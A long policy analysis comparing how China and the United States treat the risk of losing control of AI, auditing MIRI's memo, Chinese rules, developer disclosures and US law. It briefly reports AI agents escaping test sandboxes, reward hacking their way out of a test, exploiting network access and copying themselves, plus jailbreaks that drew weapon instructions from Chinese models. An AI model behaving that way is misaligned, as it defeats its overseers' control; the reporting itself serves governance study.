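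The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is a Track II channel on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, founded the Tsinghua center, which connects the dialogue to people who know how Chinese diplomacy works.

Carnegie, also in Washington, mostly analyses official texts and the people behind them, though its study of CnAISDA also drew on interviews. MIRI, which wants the race halted, used only published sources for its memo on China.

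No funding figures have turned up for any of the five, which matters because a donor who wanted cooperation could influence what they publish. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes independent safety organizations in China as generally "thinly staffed or financially opaque", and attributes this more to the rules than to a lack of concern. Chinese law places charity under the Party's leadership. Foreign non-profits must register an office or work through an approved partner, and public security authorities oversee them. After the rule on foreign non-profits took effect, many Chinese non-profits went from raising 80–90 per cent of their money abroad to raising the same share at home. As a result, few independent groups in China could confirm or contradict what Concordia tells foreigners.

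### What Concordia counts

Concordia AI published the latest edition of *State of AI Safety in China* on 14 July 2026, according to the list of posts in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. This edition covers the year to June 2026, and a companion website lets readers explore Concordia's database of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety and the groups that write them.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the notes to an American podcast, reports that the monthly output of papers in Concordia's database rose from about two in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by the middle of 2026. The May 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* counted nearly 15 a month over the previous half-year, so output has roughly quadrupled in about two years if Concordia's rules for including papers haven't changed. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, puts the figure for the United States and other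 English-speaking countries at between 50 and a few hundred. That range is too wide to show whether China is behind, or by how much.

A paper count measures how much research people do, which is only loosely related to what they fear. Concordia's definition of frontier safety includes tests for power-seeking, but also work on making models forget dangerous knowledge and on AI misuse in biology and chemistry. A researcher could write dozens of these papers without thinking about loss of control. Labenz asked a Chinese professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues at lunch compared their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The professor said no and asked whether Americans really did that.

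The research is also concentrated in a few groups. The 2024 edition named 11 that had written a substantial portion of the papers, and ChinaTalk attributes about one in ten papers in the database to the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia has written a risk framework with that laboratory, so its count includes a partner's work. This doesn't make the count wrong, and sceptics can check it in the public database.

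Concordia also runs a platform that plots the capability of 47 leading models against their safety, with loss of control as one of five areas of risk. According to Labenz, American models do better than Chinese ones, but most of that lead would disappear without OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models do best.

### An audit of MIRI's memo

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* is a list of statements, each with a footnote. The version of 13 October 2026 has 13 items. In the table, "named" means that the words MIRI quotes refer to AI going beyond human control, and "close" means that they describe very capable AI deceiving or destroying people but don't mention control. An item counts as action only if somebody set up an institution, changed a rule or imposed a duty.

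| Item | Speaker | Loss of control | Words or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, World AI Conference, 2026 | Leader | Named | Words |
| Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, Davos, 2025 | Leader | No | Words |
| Xi with Joe Biden on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Leader | No | Words |
| TC260, AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 2026 | Government body | Named | Words |
| Ambassador Zhang Jun, UN Security Council, 2023 | Government body | Named | Words |
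| Premier Li Qiang, World AI Conference, 2025 | Leader | No | Words |
| Foreign Ministry, two global proposals, 2023 and 2025 | Government body | No | Words |
| Bletchley Declaration, signed by China, 2023 | Government body | No | Words |
| Founding of CnAISDA, with a warning from Andrew Yao, 2025 | Scientists | Close | Action |
| Yi Zeng, UN Security Council, 2023 | Scientist | Close | Words |
| Yi Zeng, two open letters and an interview, 2023–24 | Scientist | Close | Words |
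| Yi Zeng and Xue Lan, panel with Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026 | Scientists | Close | Words |
| Xiao Qian, article, 2025 | Scholar | No | Words |

Leaders account for four of the 13 items, government bodies for four, and scientists and scholars for five. Three items explicitly mention loss of control, four come close to mentioning it, and six do neither. All but one of the items report statements rather than actions.

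Some of these items could be classified differently. Xi and Biden's agreement that AI should not control nuclear weapons and China's signature at Bletchley are both commitments of a sort, and counting them as action would raise that total from one to three. But none of the three items that mention loss of control would count as action even then.

The newest item, TC260's Framework 3.0, is the most informative. In it, TC260 describes AI that improves itself at an accelerating pace and warns that its development "may exceed human anticipation and control". Unlike Xi's speeches, this official text explains how control could be lost. The framework is still guidance, though. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, it imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability, a point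 MIRI leaves out.

MIRI also left out material that would have helped its case. It quotes the Foreign Ministry's 2023 proposal on using technology to prevent AI risks, but not the same text's call to keep AI under human control. It quotes Li Qiang on the need for a global framework, but not his remark in the same speech that humanity should always control AI. A writer looking for evidence of fear would probably have included both. MIRI says it is documenting a desire "to coordinate on the problem of AI", and the memo's 13 items make more sense as evidence of that than as evidence that China fears runaway AI.

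In the memo's April 2026 version, only one of 11 items, Zhang Jun's speech, explicitly mentioned loss of control. MIRI added Xi's speech in July and TC260's framework in October, so the newer examples come from a leader and an official body. MIRI also made the memo more careful. In July, it introduced Xi's quotation by saying he had warned that AI "could escape human control", which went slightly beyond his words, but it had removed the phrase by October. It also corrected the founding date of CnAISDA and had already dropped an item from April's version that relied on The Economist's interpretation of Xi's views.

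### Double counting

Yi Zeng appears in four of the memo's 13 items, all of them among the five about scientists and scholars. Counting items instead of people therefore overstates how many Chinese scientists have spoken.

The same thing happens between publications. MIRI took one of Yi Zeng's statements from an interview that Concordia published, and the names of CnAISDA's leaders from Carnegie. Concordia reported on the scientists' Shanghai statement, which its own chief executive had signed. Sixth Tone's 2024 article on Chinese worries about AI relied on Concordia's first report and also quoted Ng. Someone who reads all of these may think several sources agree, when some are repeating each other.

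Suppose a reader gives even odds that a fear is widespread among Chinese scientists, and one good report would double those odds. Four independent reports would raise the odds from 1:1 to 16:1, a probability of about 94 per cent. If all four rest on the same interview, the odds should rise only to 2:1, or about 67 per cent.

Organizations can also overlap through their staff. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both Ng and Scott Singer of Carnegie among its contributors. Carnegie has a page for the same report under the names of Singer and Munga (2026), which a reader could mistake for a separate Carnegie study. At the 2025 World AI Conference, Concordia AI and Carnegie held a workshop on AI crises with two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres. Xue Lan, who heads one of the Tsinghua centres, and Xiao Qian, deputy director of the other, both appear in MIRI's memo.

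This isn't sinister, since few people work on the subject and they naturally meet. Anyone can still look up Xi's speech and TC260's framework to confirm that they exist. But the official items aren't fully independent of each other either. An ambassador, a ministry and a premier all speak for the same government, so eight official items are better evidence that Beijing has held a position for several years than that eight people reached it separately.

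A single organization can also be counted twice among the doubters. The China Media Project published Alex Colville's criticism of Western researchers, and its tests of Chinese chatbots have appeared in the newsletter Lingua Sinica.

### Do advocates select what suits them?

Critics think advocates of engagement with China notice the encouraging material and overlook the rest. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes Singer's description of "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries. It accepts that dialogue on catastrophic risk is worthwhile, but warns that the Party's aims for AI seriously constrain the companies and scientists who take part.

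Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* calls it "tempting" for scientists disappointed by Washington to find hope in Beijing, but reports that testers used a simple trick to get DeepSeek and Alibaba models to give instructions for making drugs, explosives and anthrax. OpenAI closed the testers' accounts after a single such prompt. These failures concern misuse rather than loss of control, but they are a good reason not to assume from China's strong statements about AI safety that its models are well safeguarded.

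A third complaint is that favourable material about China's domestic policy may not show how it would act internationally. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, an older forum essay, compares China's domestic AI rules to a country's rules for nuclear power, which are little evidence of whether it would give up nuclear weapons. The same objection applies to TC260's framework, which is better evidence of worry within China than of willingness to accept limits alongside the United States.

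Proponents can reply that their sources are public. MIRI footnotes every item, often to an official text, and anyone who disagrees with the classification above can redo it in an afternoon. Some of the other evidence is harder to check because Labenz names nobody he met in China and the 2025 workshop used the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

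Footnotes also can't show what an author left out. Labenz's notes mention that five of ten companies publish safety evaluations. SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published results for 31, or 3.6 per cent. Both figures could be right, because a company that publishes results for one model out of a hundred still counts as a company that publishes. An advocate or a critic could cite only the figure that helps their case and still footnote it accurately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American figures, and companies may have run tests they didn't publish.

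The charge of selective reporting applies least to Concordia, which is the source of much of the discouraging evidence. Its first report, summarized in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, noted that China was not yet using its powerful regulatory tools against frontier risks. Sixth Tone reported Concordia's finding that the state had made no major investment in safety research. In 2025 Concordia judged Chinese companies' accounts of their safety practices "relatively generic", and in May 2026 it reported that safety against loss of control had stagnated while safeguards against misuse improved. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* listed among its main points that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

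Carnegie's researchers have also been frank about CnAISDA's lack of staff and power. Labenz, who set out to rebut the claim that China doesn't care about AI safety, begins by conceding that Chinese safeguards are weaker than the best American ones. He also calls it a real failure that Chinese companies never published the risk frameworks they promised at the 2024 Seoul summit.

MIRI's memo contains no such reservations. MIRI could answer the charge by stating a rule for what the memo includes. For example, it could list every speech on AI by a member of the Politburo Standing Committee in a given year, and report how many mention loss of control and how many mention only growth, chips or competition.

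## Where loss of control ranks among China's aims

China's leaders have warned about losing control of AI but have so far given up little to prevent it. The warnings may still be sincere, because a government can fear something without being willing to sacrifice much to avoid it. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters in September 2026 that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised" (*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the version of the Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper).

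A woman owns an old brick house in an earthquake zone. She fears earthquakes and keeps a torch and bottled water by her bed. Reinforcing the walls would cost about as much as a new kitchen, and she buys the kitchen. Her fear is real, but she gives the kitchen higher priority than protection from earthquakes. A neighbour who shares a wall with her and hopes to split the cost of reinforcing it can learn more from that choice than from the supplies by her bed.

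The third premise is that the Party-state ranks the risk of losing control of AI high enough to act on it. How high it must rank depends on the level of cooperation. A channel for warning of incidents (level two) requires China to give up little, so a fairly low ranking could be enough. A limit on frontier AI (level four) requires a higher ranking, because China would have to give up some growth or some of its hope of catching up with the United States.

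### What Chinese law requires

China's binding AI rules are strict, but most of them have little to do with loss of control. Since November 2025, developers have had to check that at least 96 per cent of a chatbot's training material is "safe", and that the chatbot refuses at least 95 per cent of test questions likely to draw a forbidden answer. 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, a Kyrgyz agency's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, adds that regulators removed about 960,000 pieces of "illegal or harmful" content in three months. Developers must also register their chatbots and label what they generate, and separate rules cover services that imitate human companions. According to a single unconfirmed report, Mills's (2026) *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, regulators punished two apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for labelling breaches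 in 2026.

No known rule sets a similar pass mark for how a model behaves when someone tries to switch it off. The closest measures are mostly advisory or unfinished.

| Measure | Date | Bearing on loss of control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content tests and registration for chatbots | 2023–25 | None directly | Binding |
| Labels on AI-generated content | 2025 | None | Binding |
| Reporting of serious cyber incidents | 2025 | Would cover some escapes | Binding |
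| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Name "operational loss of control" as a risk | Policy guidance |
| Safety standard for AI agents | July 2026 | Covers misused tools and agents that depart from their instructions | Binding once issued; being drafted |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Describes how control could be lost | Advisory |
| Registration of technology exports | October 2026 | Covers AI that can escape sandboxes or copy itself | Binding |
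| Ban on exporting such AI | October 2026 | As above | Draft |

China's rule on cyber incidents comes closest to a binding duty to report dangerous autonomous behavior by AI. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that companies must report serious incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. A Chinese laboratory would therefore probably have to tell the government if its agents broke into another company's systems, but it might not have to if its model copied itself during an internal test without harming anyone.

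The May guidelines say more about stopping an agent. In them, three agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration, told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and said that users should keep the final decision. Reuters describes these as requirements. But *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, an analysis by lawyers on the legal site Mondaq, calls the guidelines a policy document (政策文件), so a company that ignored them would not necessarily be breaking the law.

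The safety standard for agents should have more force. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), an article from a Chinese telecoms newspaper, reports that the national standards authority approved the project in July and that China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, is one of three organizations leading the drafting. The article's list of dangers includes leaked information, runaway permissions, misused tools and "deviation from intent" (意图偏离), which is close to what Western researchers mean by misalignment. However, the standard will cover agents offered to the public. The American models that broke into real systems in 2026 did so during tests, so the standard might not apply to a Chinese model that escaped in the same way.

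In October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed banning the export of AI that is good at escaping sandboxes or copying itself. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the wider package of export controls would help "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. This is the clearest case of a Chinese ministry using the fear of losing control to justify a restriction on companies. But the ban would cover only exports, so a company could still build such a system and run it in China.

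The ban could still do some good if the ministries adopt it. It should stop developers from posting the most dangerous models online, where nobody could recall them. Developers would also need to measure a model's ability to escape or copy itself to find out whether the ban applied, so the ban might in effect require testing that no rule spells out. For now, only export registration is compulsory. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) suggests that officials want the registration data to decide what to license. It also finds that many of the proposed controls, including those on frontier models, are mainly meant to protect Chinese intellectual property.

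A general AI law may come later. In its legislative plan for 2026, the State Council called for faster work on a law for AI's "healthy development", according to *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, an English policy briefing. Trial measures on ethics reviews, which a bulletin from the Institute of Physics in Beijing reprinted in spring 2026, may also give researchers some duties.

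Beijing can hold companies back when it wants to. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration finished its rules on generative AI, and they released many of the chatbots only after the rules took effect that August. The delay set them back when OpenAI was already far ahead. The government accepted that setback largely to control what chatbots say. There is no known case of it holding back a Chinese model because the model might escape human control.

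### What the growth plans ask for

The State Council launched the AI Plus initiative in 2025 to spread AI through most of Chinese life. Cowhig lists its six areas as science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) reports that Beijing wants widespread integration by 2027.

China's safety measures and growth plans are often in the same documents. The guidelines that mention "operational loss of control" are also meant to help carry out AI Plus, and both purposes appear in the title of the official summary, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The officials who would have to slow AI down are also responsible for speeding it up. The Cyberspace Administration, which oversees the safety frameworks, was one of eight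 agencies behind MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), a plan to put AI into factories.

China's current Five-Year Plan runs from 2026 to 2030, and local governments write their own plans to match. The south-western city of Chongqing published its AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (重庆市人民政府, 2026), in July. By 2030 the city wants a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan, more than 90 per cent uptake of new AI devices and agents, and a system of safety governance and supervision that is "basically sound" (基本健全). The first two targets are measurable, but it would be hard to prove that anyone had missed the third. One city's plan can't represent the whole country, but it does show how officials put national aims into practice.

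The Party's usual formula is harder to interpret. In his article, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". "Baseline" could mean a limit that no amount of growth justifies breaching, which would rank security first. It could also mean a minimum that officials meet before turning to goals they care about more. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China weighed development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

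Public spending would help show how China ranks its aims, but no figures have turned up that divide its AI funding between development and safety. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that China is producing more safety papers, but it found no figures for how much money reaches independent researchers. On development, Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* cites an official think tank's estimate that Chinese robotics alone raised 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Not all of that money is public, so the estimate doesn't measure state spending.

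Even complete spending accounts would need careful reading, because testing a model usually costs far less than training it. A government could spend 1 per cent of its AI budget on safety and still test every important model. It is more useful to know whether the money pays for enough testers. In mid-2025, China's AI safety association had no visible staff or budget of its own.

The State Council's instructions to local governments on 24 October 2026 are a better guide to Beijing's priorities. They covered how to keep AI Plus from destroying too many jobs. According to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*, the State Council told local governments to be "steady and cautious" about how widely and quickly labour-intensive industries adopt AI. Officials would have to assess the risk before approving projects likely to cause major job losses.

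So the Chinese government will ask for slower AI when it is worried enough about the consequences. The request covers the use of AI in workplaces rather than the training of frontier models, and Colville points out that companies often find ways around laws that protect jobs. But companies face no comparable request to assess the risk of losing control before they train a larger model. Unemployment may seem more urgent because people are already complaining about it. Soon after the State Council's request, social media users threatened to boycott Lao Gan Ma, a popular chilli sauce, over claims, which the company denied, that AI had replaced most of its quality inspectors.

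### What Chinese developers publish

Developers could test for dangerous autonomy even if the government doesn't require it. Some do, but outsiders see few of the results. In 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents involving their own agents, Colville reviewed Chinese laboratories' technical papers. He found reports of agents exploiting network access that their sandboxes allowed and sometimes crashing internal systems, but no reports of an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or harming another organization.

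That could mean no such escape had happened, or that nobody had looked for one or published it. Many of the laboratories withhold details of their safety tests and have no policy to protect whistleblowers. The government can also affect what they disclose. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, but later took it down and said future findings would go through state databases.

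Chinese engineers who build AI models discuss one cause of lost control, reward hacking, quite openly. A model that reward hacks scores well on a task without doing what its makers wanted. OpenAI named this as a main reason its agents hacked their way out of a test in July 2026. In a paper that June, Alibaba's Qwen team called reward hacking "not a bug that can be patched" and said it was an inevitable result of training hard towards an imperfect goal. This is a franker account of the problem than anything Xi has said.

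Developers have taken some precautions, with mixed results. Moonshot removed dangerous cyber material from a model's training data, yet it scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark. TC260 had recommended removing material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in the same way. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, got past the restrictions of a British government test environment in August 2026, and the company didn't respond when Reuters asked about it.

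At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Yang Xiaofang, an agent safety specialist at Alibaba, urged companies to monitor agents for as long as they run instead of reacting to failures, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路*. ByteDance was expanding its safety tests by October. But the risk frameworks that Chinese companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit had not appeared by mid-2026. Those frameworks should have explained when the companies would stop developing or releasing a model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework doesn't replace them, because a state-backed institute can't commit Alibaba or Moonshot to anything.

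### The Foreign Ministry's reply

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower frontier AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Two days later a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry for its view. The Chinese transcript of the ministry's answer doesn't quite show that Beijing rejects restraint, although people soon cited the answer as evidence that it does.

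According to Xinhua's Chinese report, the reporter mentioned the call to slow down and then Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. Guo Jiakun, the spokesman, replied that all sides should promote open and inclusive AI, and that spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事), confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance. He didn't say whether AI development should slow down.

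The English version, Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), makes him sound more dismissive of the danger. "Fear-mongering" suggests he thought Americans were exaggerating the risks of AI. "Threat narratives" could just as easily refer to Americans describing China as a threat, which was the second half of the question.

Other evidence suggests that Beijing opposes a slower pace. Leia Wang, a scholar at Carnegie, told CBS News that China's government had rejected calls to slow down because it saw them as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". The state-run China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook".

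But these replies were all to a proposal that would have kept China behind. Amodei wanted "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", and to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. His company, Anthropic, takes the same position in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which argues that democracies "must lead". China might refuse to slow down on those terms but still accept a slowdown by both countries.

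Beijing might reject any limit on frontier AI, or it might reject only limits that keep America ahead. It would have turned down Amodei's proposal in either case, so the refusal is weak evidence about which is true. An offer of equal limits on both countries' largest training runs, with no demand that China stay behind, would be a much better test. Washington is not publicly known to have made such an offer, and Trump dismissed slowing down on the same day Guo spoke.

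*China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) takes the more hopeful view that Beijing wants an equal say in setting international AI standards. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the difficulty to NPR. If the United States wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its access to chips, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

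Guo could have said that China would slow down if the chip controls ended, but he didn't. This is weak evidence, because spokesmen rarely announce new policy at daily briefings. But even on Lim's reading, Beijing puts equality with the United States ahead of reducing the danger soon. A government that ranked loss of control first might accept staying behind the United States to avoid it. There may still be a level-four agreement that both countries would sign, but American negotiators should expect China to want concessions on chips in return.

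### Deferral or indifference

Proponents of cooperation can reply that Beijing ranks the risk low because Chinese models have been less dangerous. As of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was thought to have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, the threshold in the draft export controls. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth as many. A country that is behind can reasonably spend its money on catching up while the leading country discovers the dangers, and then copy that country's tests. China may intend to do more about the risk once it has caught up.

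This reply fits the timing of China's measures fairly well. Beijing began drafting a binding standard for agents and proposed the export ban in 2026, as Chinese models got closer to the frontier. In September, Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, finds that it is getting harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a minor issue. If loss of control ranks higher among Beijing's concerns as models become more capable, evidence from 2024 or 2025 will understate how much Beijing cares about it now.

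If China waits, it may not notice when it should stop. The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor warning of danger. Moonshot's models came close to the American frontier in hacking and got around a British test while China was still behind in computing power. Developers are best placed to see the danger coming, but no known binding rule requires them to look for it. Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download. The government could delay a chatbot's release in 2023, but it can't take back a model that thousands of people have already copied.

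Being behind can also become a permanent excuse for Beijing not to address loss of control. If it waits until it has caught up, and the United States keeps advancing, the risk will always seem to be another country's problem.

From outside, a government that is putting off action on loss of control can look the same as one that doesn't care about it. Its preparations should show the difference. Preparations would suggest that China is waiting to act, and their absence after many years would suggest that it won't. One such preparation would be a rule stating in advance what a developer must do once a model can copy itself or evade its overseers. Another would be a team with the staff, money and legal power to check for those abilities. The most convincing evidence would be a delay to a leading Chinese model because it failed such a check.

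China has some of what it would need to act on loss of control later. The draft export list shows that officials can write rules that apply once a model reaches a certain size or ability, though these rules are about exports. China is less equipped to enforce such rules. Several institutes test models, but none is known to have the power to stop one, and no Chinese model is known to have been delayed by this testing. Deferral still fits the evidence better than indifference, because an indifferent government would have had little reason to put sandbox escapes and self-copying on a list of banned exports.

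The final text of the agent standard should make this clearer. If it deals only with leaked data and misused tools in consumer products, Beijing will have regulated problems that Chinese customers already complain about. If it requires developers to prove before release that they can stop an agent that is trying to avoid being stopped, the government will have given something up to reduce the risk of losing control.

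## The same tests applied to the United States

Xi Jinping talks about losing control of AI more than Donald Trump does, but neither government has done much to prevent it. China's record looks weak compared with what a badly frightened government might do, but less weak compared with the American record.

The table asks the same five questions of both governments, with answers as of early December 2026.

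| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What has the leader said about loss of control? | Xi has warned of it and wants AI "always under human control" | Trump dismissed calls for guardrails as a "SICK conspiracy", then said AI had "some bad elements" |
| What does national law require? | Binding rules on cyber incidents would cover some escapes; a binding standard for AI agents is still in draft | No federal law on frontier AI; testing before release is officially voluntary |
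| What does a public body test? | The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for self-replication and deception | The federal testing centre has stopped publishing its safety reports; a recent public benchmark covers chemistry |
| What does the state spend on safety? | Unknown | $10 million a year on the testing centre; total unknown |
| Has the government slowed development? | No known case over loss of control | It temporarily banned one Anthropic model, for unclear reasons; companies chose to pause training themselves |

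China does better on the first question and arguably on the third, and the United States does better on the last. Their spending can't be compared, because the only American figure covers a single office and there is none for China.

### A comparison from 2024

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compares public statements from the two countries. It quotes experts in both who worried about AI escaping human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. The value of this evidence depends on how Wasil and Durgin chose the quotations.

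The search of Chinese sources began with the term for artificial general intelligence (通用人工智能), which led to further terms such as "existential risk" (生存风险) and "alignment" (对齐). It gave priority to officials and to academics at leading institutions that advise the government. The American search was similar but concentrated on policymakers and on testimony to bodies such as Congress.

Scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of an intelligence explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". Fang Binxing, a network security specialist at Guangzhou University, imagined machines that would harm people to defend their "right to survive". In 2024 the standards committee TC260 told AI providers to be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. But in the same document it told providers to suspend users who repeatedly enter "illegal, unhealthy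 information". Wasil and Durgin attribute the fear of existential risk only to an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars.

Representative Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore. Four senators asked congressional committees to assess how likely artificial general intelligence was and how dangerous it would be. Yoshua Bengio gave the clearest description of loss of control. He works in Montreal and counts as an American voice here only because he testified before the Senate.

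This method can show that some people are worried, but not how common the worry is. A scientist who thinks existential risk is nonsense may never write the words "existential risk", so the search would miss them. Wasil and Durgin also looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, which excludes sceptics who did use the search terms. And they don't report how many texts they looked through. If ten thousand texts from one country contained a thousand warnings and ten thousand from another contained twenty, a paper that quoted half a dozen from each would make the two countries look equally worried.

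Wasil and Durgin say that their approach was subjective and not meant to be comprehensive, so citing their paper as a measure of opinion would be a mistake. The paper also isn't independent of other evidence about China. Its references for all four Chinese scholars it quotes by name (Fang, Yi Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Bo) lead to one website, *Chinese Perspectives on AI Safety*, which Concordia AI runs.

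The half of the paper about the United States is out of date. It quotes the US AI Safety Institute's plan to lead an international network and notes that China had announced no such institute. China has since founded one, and the American institute has dropped "safety" from its name.

### What Trump has said and signed

On 14 September 2026, after Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had called for more government oversight, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he argued constraining AI could let China overtake America. Ten days later, Xi visited the White House. *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (The Business Times, 2026) contrasts Xi's call for AI safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs.

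Trump sounded more careful in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. He said AI was "almost completely good", but "we have to watch it" and be "very careful in managing those bad elements". He also opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). His "bad elements" could mean hackers as easily as runaway systems, so the speech is weaker evidence of a fear of losing control than Xi's speech in July is.

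Trump's government has been more cautious than his posts. In June he signed an order giving federal officials 30 days to inspect new models before release, according to 444.hu's Hungarian report *Trump az AI-modellek állami ellenőrzéséről írt alá rendeletet* (2026). That report describes the inspection as compulsory, but later reports call the resulting framework voluntary. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, it did not disclose the document, the tests or a starting date.

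The framework may be less voluntary than it sounds. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests that the administration's current approach already amounts to requiring approval before release. The Korea Times also mentions a temporary ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump boasted of stopping the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. It isn't clear whether the ban was related to loss of control, since the administration was also in a wider dispute with Anthropic.

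Two weeks after the "SICK conspiracy" post, Trump signed an accord with the heads of the leading American AI companies. He called it morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report, but it is voluntary and the government has no legal means to enforce it. In December the White House announced dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. By then they are also to announce controls meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", wording that fits the escapes of the summer well.

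### State laws and federal bills

The binding American rules on frontier AI come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, including any loss of control that causes death or injury. China has no known binding rule that refers to loss of control so directly. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027.

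The federal government has tried to weaken such laws. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) describes a December 2025 order in which Trump made "global AI dominance" national policy and told officials to identify "onerous" state laws that the Justice Department could challenge in court. States that kept such laws could also lose their share of about $21 billion in broadband funds. The Justice Department had not brought any such challenge by March 2026, but the order shows that Washington, much like Beijing, puts growth ahead of caution.

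Congress may eventually change this. Beyer, whom Wasil and Durgin quoted in 2024 as worried about extinction, is now a sponsor of the draft SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would put government testers inside AI companies, let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models, and allow limits on how fast developers increase their models' abilities. Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

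Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders. The year's most serious escape began during a test of an unreleased model. China's draft standard for AI agents may have the same gap.

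### Federal testing and its budget

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, is the federal office that tests AI models. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned a few months later. By August members of Congress were asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its AI safety reports. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would leave for the White House.

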